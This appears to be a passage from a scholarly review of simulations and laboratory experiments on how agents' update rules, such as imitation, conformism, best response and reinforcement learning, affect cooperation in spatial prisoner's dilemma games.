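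Selection between rules favoured cooperators less in Moyano and Sánchez's simulations. They tested imitate-the-best, the replicator rule and the Moran rule in pairs, with 10,000 agents on a square lattice. When agents could not change their rules, even 1% of agents using the replicator rule clearly reduced cooperation among those who imitated the best. Letting agents copy rules sometimes preserved cooperation. At a temptation ratio of 0.2, with 12% of agents imitating the best and 88% using the Moran rule, cooperators vanished within about 300 generations if the rules were fixed. If agents could copy rules, everyone ended up imitating the best and about three-quarters cooperated.

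The most frequent winner, however, was the replicator rule, under which cooperators die out on this lattice. Agents using it change less often than the others, so they also give up their rule less often. Moyano and Sánchez tested this explanation by slowing down agents who used the Moran rule. These agents beat the replicator rule when they updated only once every 100 generations, but not when they updated once every ten. Slowness can't be the whole explanation, because slow imitators of the best did not eliminate faster ones. The results were very similar when Moyano and Sánchez lowered S to −0.2, which raises the risk ratio to 0.2.

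Cardillo, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2010), in *Coevolution of strategies and update rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma game*, repeated the contest on networks of 5,000 agents with an average of six links, at temptation ratios from 0 to 1. The replicator rule again eliminated the Moran rule everywhere. When imitate-the-best competed with the Moran rule on a random network, both survived where cooperation did. The population split into cooperators who all imitated the best and defectors who all used the Moran rule. This is probably because cooperators need clusters, and agents who imitate the best hold clusters together better. In the earlier table, a cooperator at the edge of a cluster has a 24% chance of defecting under the Moran rule and none under imitate-the-best. A similar split appeared between imitate-the-best and the replicator rule at a temptation ratio of about 0.3. Such a population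 would look like a mix of committed cooperators and committed defectors, although its members differ only in how they learn.

In networks where a few agents have very many links, however, a mixture of the Moran rule and imitate-the-best could produce more cooperation than imitate-the-best alone, even when the Moran rule later disappeared.

Takesue (2019), in *Roles of mutation rate and co-existence of multiple strategy updating rules*, mixed pairwise imitators with aspiration-based agents on a lattice where each agent had eight neighbours. Agents never changed their updating rules. At temptation ratios up to 0.4, the mixture usually produced less cooperation than the average of two separate populations, one for each rule, because the aspiration-based agents switched strategies at times that broke up the imitators' clusters. Mutation disrupted the clusters in a similar way.

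The exception was a low aspiration combined with frequent mutation. An agent with an aspiration of 0.1 per neighbour aims to earn 0.8 in total. A cooperator with one cooperating neighbour earns 1 and has a 12% chance of switching, and with two cooperating neighbours it almost never switches. With an aspiration of 0.5 per neighbour, it would almost certainly switch in both cases. The agents with low aspirations kept cooperating even at a mutation rate of 10%, at which cooperation collapsed in populations of imitators alone, and they gave the imitators reliable partners. They behave much like unconditional cooperators, but only because their aspirations are low. Mutation also keeps supplying new cooperators in these runs, so part of the cooperation does not result from either rule.

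### Copying the way others copy

In the studies above, agents compare payoffs to decide whose rule to copy, even if the rule they adopt ignores the payoffs of others. Chavalarias removes this inconsistency in his "metamimetic games", where agents use the same rule to choose both their behaviour and their next rule. An agent that copies success becomes a conformist if its most successful neighbour is one, and from then on follows the majority.

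*Metamimetic Games* describes a version with two agents. If A cooperates and copies success while B defects and conforms, B earns more. A therefore adopts B's conformism, which leads it to defect. At the same moment B, whose move differs from A's, adopts A's rule of copying success. Since A earned less by cooperating, B has no reason under its new rule to copy that move, and both agents then defect permanently.

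In *Meta-mimetism in Spatial Games*, Chavalarias gave agents on Nowak and May's lattice several rules, including copying the most successful neighbour, the majority, the minority or a random neighbour. About 70% ended up as conformists, who copy the majority, and about 20% copied the most successful neighbour. Because conformists ignore payoffs, one whose neighbours mostly cooperate will keep cooperating however much a nearby defector earns. Conformism can therefore protect cooperation, but it protects defection equally well where most neighbours defect.

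People may also look at how well whole groups are doing. *When groups attract* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) simulated public goods games in overlapping groups. An agent picks one of its groups, then a member of that group, and copies both that member's behaviour and its rule for choosing whom to copy. One rule favours successful groups and then picks any member, another picks any group and then favours successful members, and a third favours success at both steps. If the game multiplies contributions by r, a group of g members with n cooperators earns an average of n(r − 1)/g per member. Successful groups therefore contain many cooperators, although the most successful individuals within them are defectors.

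In five networks of political collaboration, cooperators outnumbered defectors under the second rule only when r was on average more than 1.21 times the group size, at which point there is no dilemma left. Under the group rule, 0.10 times the group size was enough. When all three rules competed, cooperators were also more likely to use the group rule. However, every combination of strategy and rule persists in this model because of mutation. In one co-authorship network, cooperators using the group rule made up 15.1% of the population, and those using each of the other rules about 12.8%. Mutation without selection would have put each at 16.7%, so selection reduced all three kinds of cooperator, but reduced those using the group rule least.

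*Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (2026) lets agents differ in how much weight they give to their own results and to those of their neighbours. These differences can make cooperation succeed on networks that would otherwise suppress it. But without mutation, every run ends with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, so these differences do not preserve a minority of cooperators in this model.

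### Five strategies under two rules

Myopic best response looks like the worst rule for altruists. In the first table it made the cooperator defect immediately, and in any prisoner's dilemma with only two behaviours it leads everyone to defect. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, show that this can change when agents choose among strategies for a repeated game. Their agents have five options:

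- always cooperate
- always defect
- tit-for-tat
- win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats its last move if the result was good enough and otherwise changes
- extortion, which cooperates just often enough to keep the extortioner's payoff at a fixed multiple, χ, of the partner's

Agents play a donation game with b − c = 1, so both dilemma ratios equal b − 1. In one version, they update by pairwise imitation. In the other, each agent compares its payoff with what a randomly drawn alternative strategy would earn against the same neighbours, and usually switches if the alternative is better.

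Under pairwise imitation, unconditional cooperators die out at every value of b and χ. Win-stay-lose-shift takes over in weaker dilemmas. Once both ratios exceed about 0.74, defectors replace win-stay-lose-shift players, tit-for-tat players replace defectors, and win-stay-lose-shift players replace tit-for-tat players in a repeating cycle.

Under myopic updating, win-stay-lose-shift again takes over in weaker dilemmas, but all five strategies coexist in stronger ones. Szolnoki and Perc trace how this coexistence develops on a square lattice with b = 1.8 and χ = 1.5, which makes both dilemma ratios 0.8. They start with only win-stay-lose-shift players.

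1. **Defectors appear.** Suppose one of a win-stay-lose-shift player's four neighbours happens to defect. The player cooperates with this neighbour every other round, so it loses 0.4, and it earns 1 from each of the other three, a total of 2.6. By defecting it would earn 0.9 from each of the three, or 2.7. One defector is therefore enough to start a patch.
2. **Extortioners and tit-for-tat players drift in.** Both end up defecting against defectors and earn nothing from them, exactly as another defector would. Within a patch of defectors, their numbers change by chance.
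3. **Cooperators follow.** An unconditional cooperator earns about 0.74 from an extortioner, while a defector, a tit-for-tat player or another extortioner earns nothing. With three extortioners and one defector as neighbours, a cooperator earns 1.4 in total. Any tit-for-tat players nearby help, because a cooperator earns 1 from each of them.
4. **The others return.** Where cooperators become common, defecting or playing win-stay-lose-shift pays better again, and the sequence starts over.

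Defectors appeared after about five updates per agent, extortioners and tit-for-tat players after ten, and cooperators after 30. By 100 updates per agent, a stable mixture covered the lattice. On networks where a few agents have very many links, the five strategies coexisted at every value of b that Szolnoki and Perc tried.

This result holds in populations of up to a million, so chance does not explain it. The cooperators depend on agents being able to try strategies that none of their neighbours use. This resembles mutation, except that a new strategy usually lasts only if it improves the agent's payoff. The mechanism also needs extortioners, and none of the experimental classifications described earlier has a category for them. A player who cooperates with an extortioner because no other strategy gives a higher payoff is closer to a selfish agent than to an altruist, and remains an unconditional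 cooperator only until its neighbours change.

### Which rule people use

People can copy successful neighbours only if they know what those neighbours earn. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes this requirement as often unrealistic. Laboratory experiments can meet it by showing participants everyone's payoffs, which creates the conditions most favourable to imitation.

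Grujić and colleagues showed players these payoffs in their lattice experiment. More than 70% of moves matched the previous move of the player's most successful neighbour. But with only two possible moves, many matches are accidental, so the researchers shuffled the players' positions a thousand times, keeping each player's sequence of moves intact, and counted the matches again. Matches were about as frequent between these artificial neighbours, who could not have copied one another. In simulations of imitate-the-best with the same grid and payoffs, cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100%, never near the 20% in the experiment. In the questionnaire, no player said they had copied the best neighbour. Grujić and colleagues add that the shuffling test cannot strictly rule out such copying.

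Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, had already looked for imitation among 400 German students. The students played 25 rounds in groups of 16, and each student had four neighbours. The payoffs were T = 40, R = 30, P = 10 and S = 0 cents, which make the game a strict dilemma with both ratios at 0.5. By the border condition above, clusters of cooperators should be able to advance if everyone imitates the best.

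At the start, 62% of choices fitted imitate-the-best. Random choices would fit half the time, so if 38% did not fit, another 38% would have fitted by chance, leaving only 24% as real imitation. The choices that did not fit became about 4% rarer each round, which still leaves about 30% of choices random by round 25. Even when all four neighbours had just made the same move as they had, defectors switched 25% of the time and cooperators 28%, although the cooperator figure comes from only 45 cases.

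So much switching would destroy clusters. If every cooperator in a block of nine has a 28% chance of defecting, all nine will keep cooperating through a single round only 5% of the time. Cooperation indeed started at about 70% and declined in the same way whether players kept their neighbours or received new ones each round. A simulation that combined imitate-the-best with this much random choice reproduced the decline. Grujić and colleagues suspect that some of the apparently random changes were deliberate, such as attempts to restart cooperation or exploit it.

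*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) applied the shuffling test to the students' data. This time imitation was slightly but significantly more common than expected by chance. Defection was nearly always the most successful move in the neighbourhood, so anyone who defected for any reason seemed to be imitating. No student cooperated in all 25 rounds, while 11 of the 400 always defected.

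A better test compares people who can see their neighbours' payoffs with people who cannot. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, made this comparison with 144 participants in Brussels, using payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, which make both dilemma ratios 0.25. Cooperation fell from about 50% to between 30% and 40% in both conditions. But players who saw payoffs were more likely to switch to a more successful neighbour's move, especially when the difference was large, and their odds of cooperating were about 28% lower. Some imitation is plausible, but the analysis overstates the precision of the 28% because it treats thousands of decisions as independent, although they came from only nine groups whose members reacted to one another.

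The rule people use may therefore depend on what they can see. *Evolving Rules* (2025) likewise reports that in experiments where participants act as competing firms, imitation and best response often appear side by side, in proportions that vary with the information available.

These findings count most against the idea that clustering lets altruists persist among humans. People imitate too little and change their behaviour too often for stable clusters to form, and when they do imitate, they mostly copy defectors. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012) reaches the same conclusion from theory. If agents respond to how many neighbours cooperated instead of to payoffs, as people seem to, cooperation settles at the same low level on every network. These results do not affect models of bacteria, where success means reproduction.

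Laboratory evidence about how people choose moves is a weaker objection to the replicator equation, because the equation can describe slow changes in the mix of types and does not require anyone to copy a neighbour's last move. An hour-long experiment shows how people choose moves but gives little evidence about how they became conditional cooperators.

In *Learning dynamics explains human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma on networks*, Cimini and Sánchez (2014) asked which update rule could have produced the moody conditional cooperators of the lattice experiment. Each simulated agent played the moody rule with its own probabilities of cooperating, which it adjusted by one of several update rules. Under imitation, each run usually ended with only one set of probabilities remaining, and that set differed from run to run. Best response always led to full defection because these agents, unlike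 Szolnoki and Perc's, could not choose among repeated-game strategies.

Only reinforcement learning matched the experiments. Agents repeated moves whose payoffs met their aspirations and avoided moves whose payoffs did not, ignoring what others earned. With an aspiration halfway between P and R, cooperation settled at about 30% on every kind of network, and the agents' probabilities of cooperating were close to those of real players. *Dilution, Diffusion and Symbiosis in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma with Reinforcement Learning* (Mangold, Fernandes and Vainstein, 2025) reports that learning agents on a lattice can also behave much like agents with fixed update rules, so the pattern of cooperation alone may not reveal which rule the agents use.

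Reinforcement learning explains the moody majority, but not the few players who always cooperate. In Cimini and Sánchez's simulations, all the agents who learn move towards similar moody behaviour. Cooperation dropped to 25% when players who always defect made up 20% of the population, and to 20% when they made up 40%, but the other players learned the same behaviour as before. The defectors persisted only because the simulation did not allow them to learn, and unconditional cooperators would also persist only if they could not learn.
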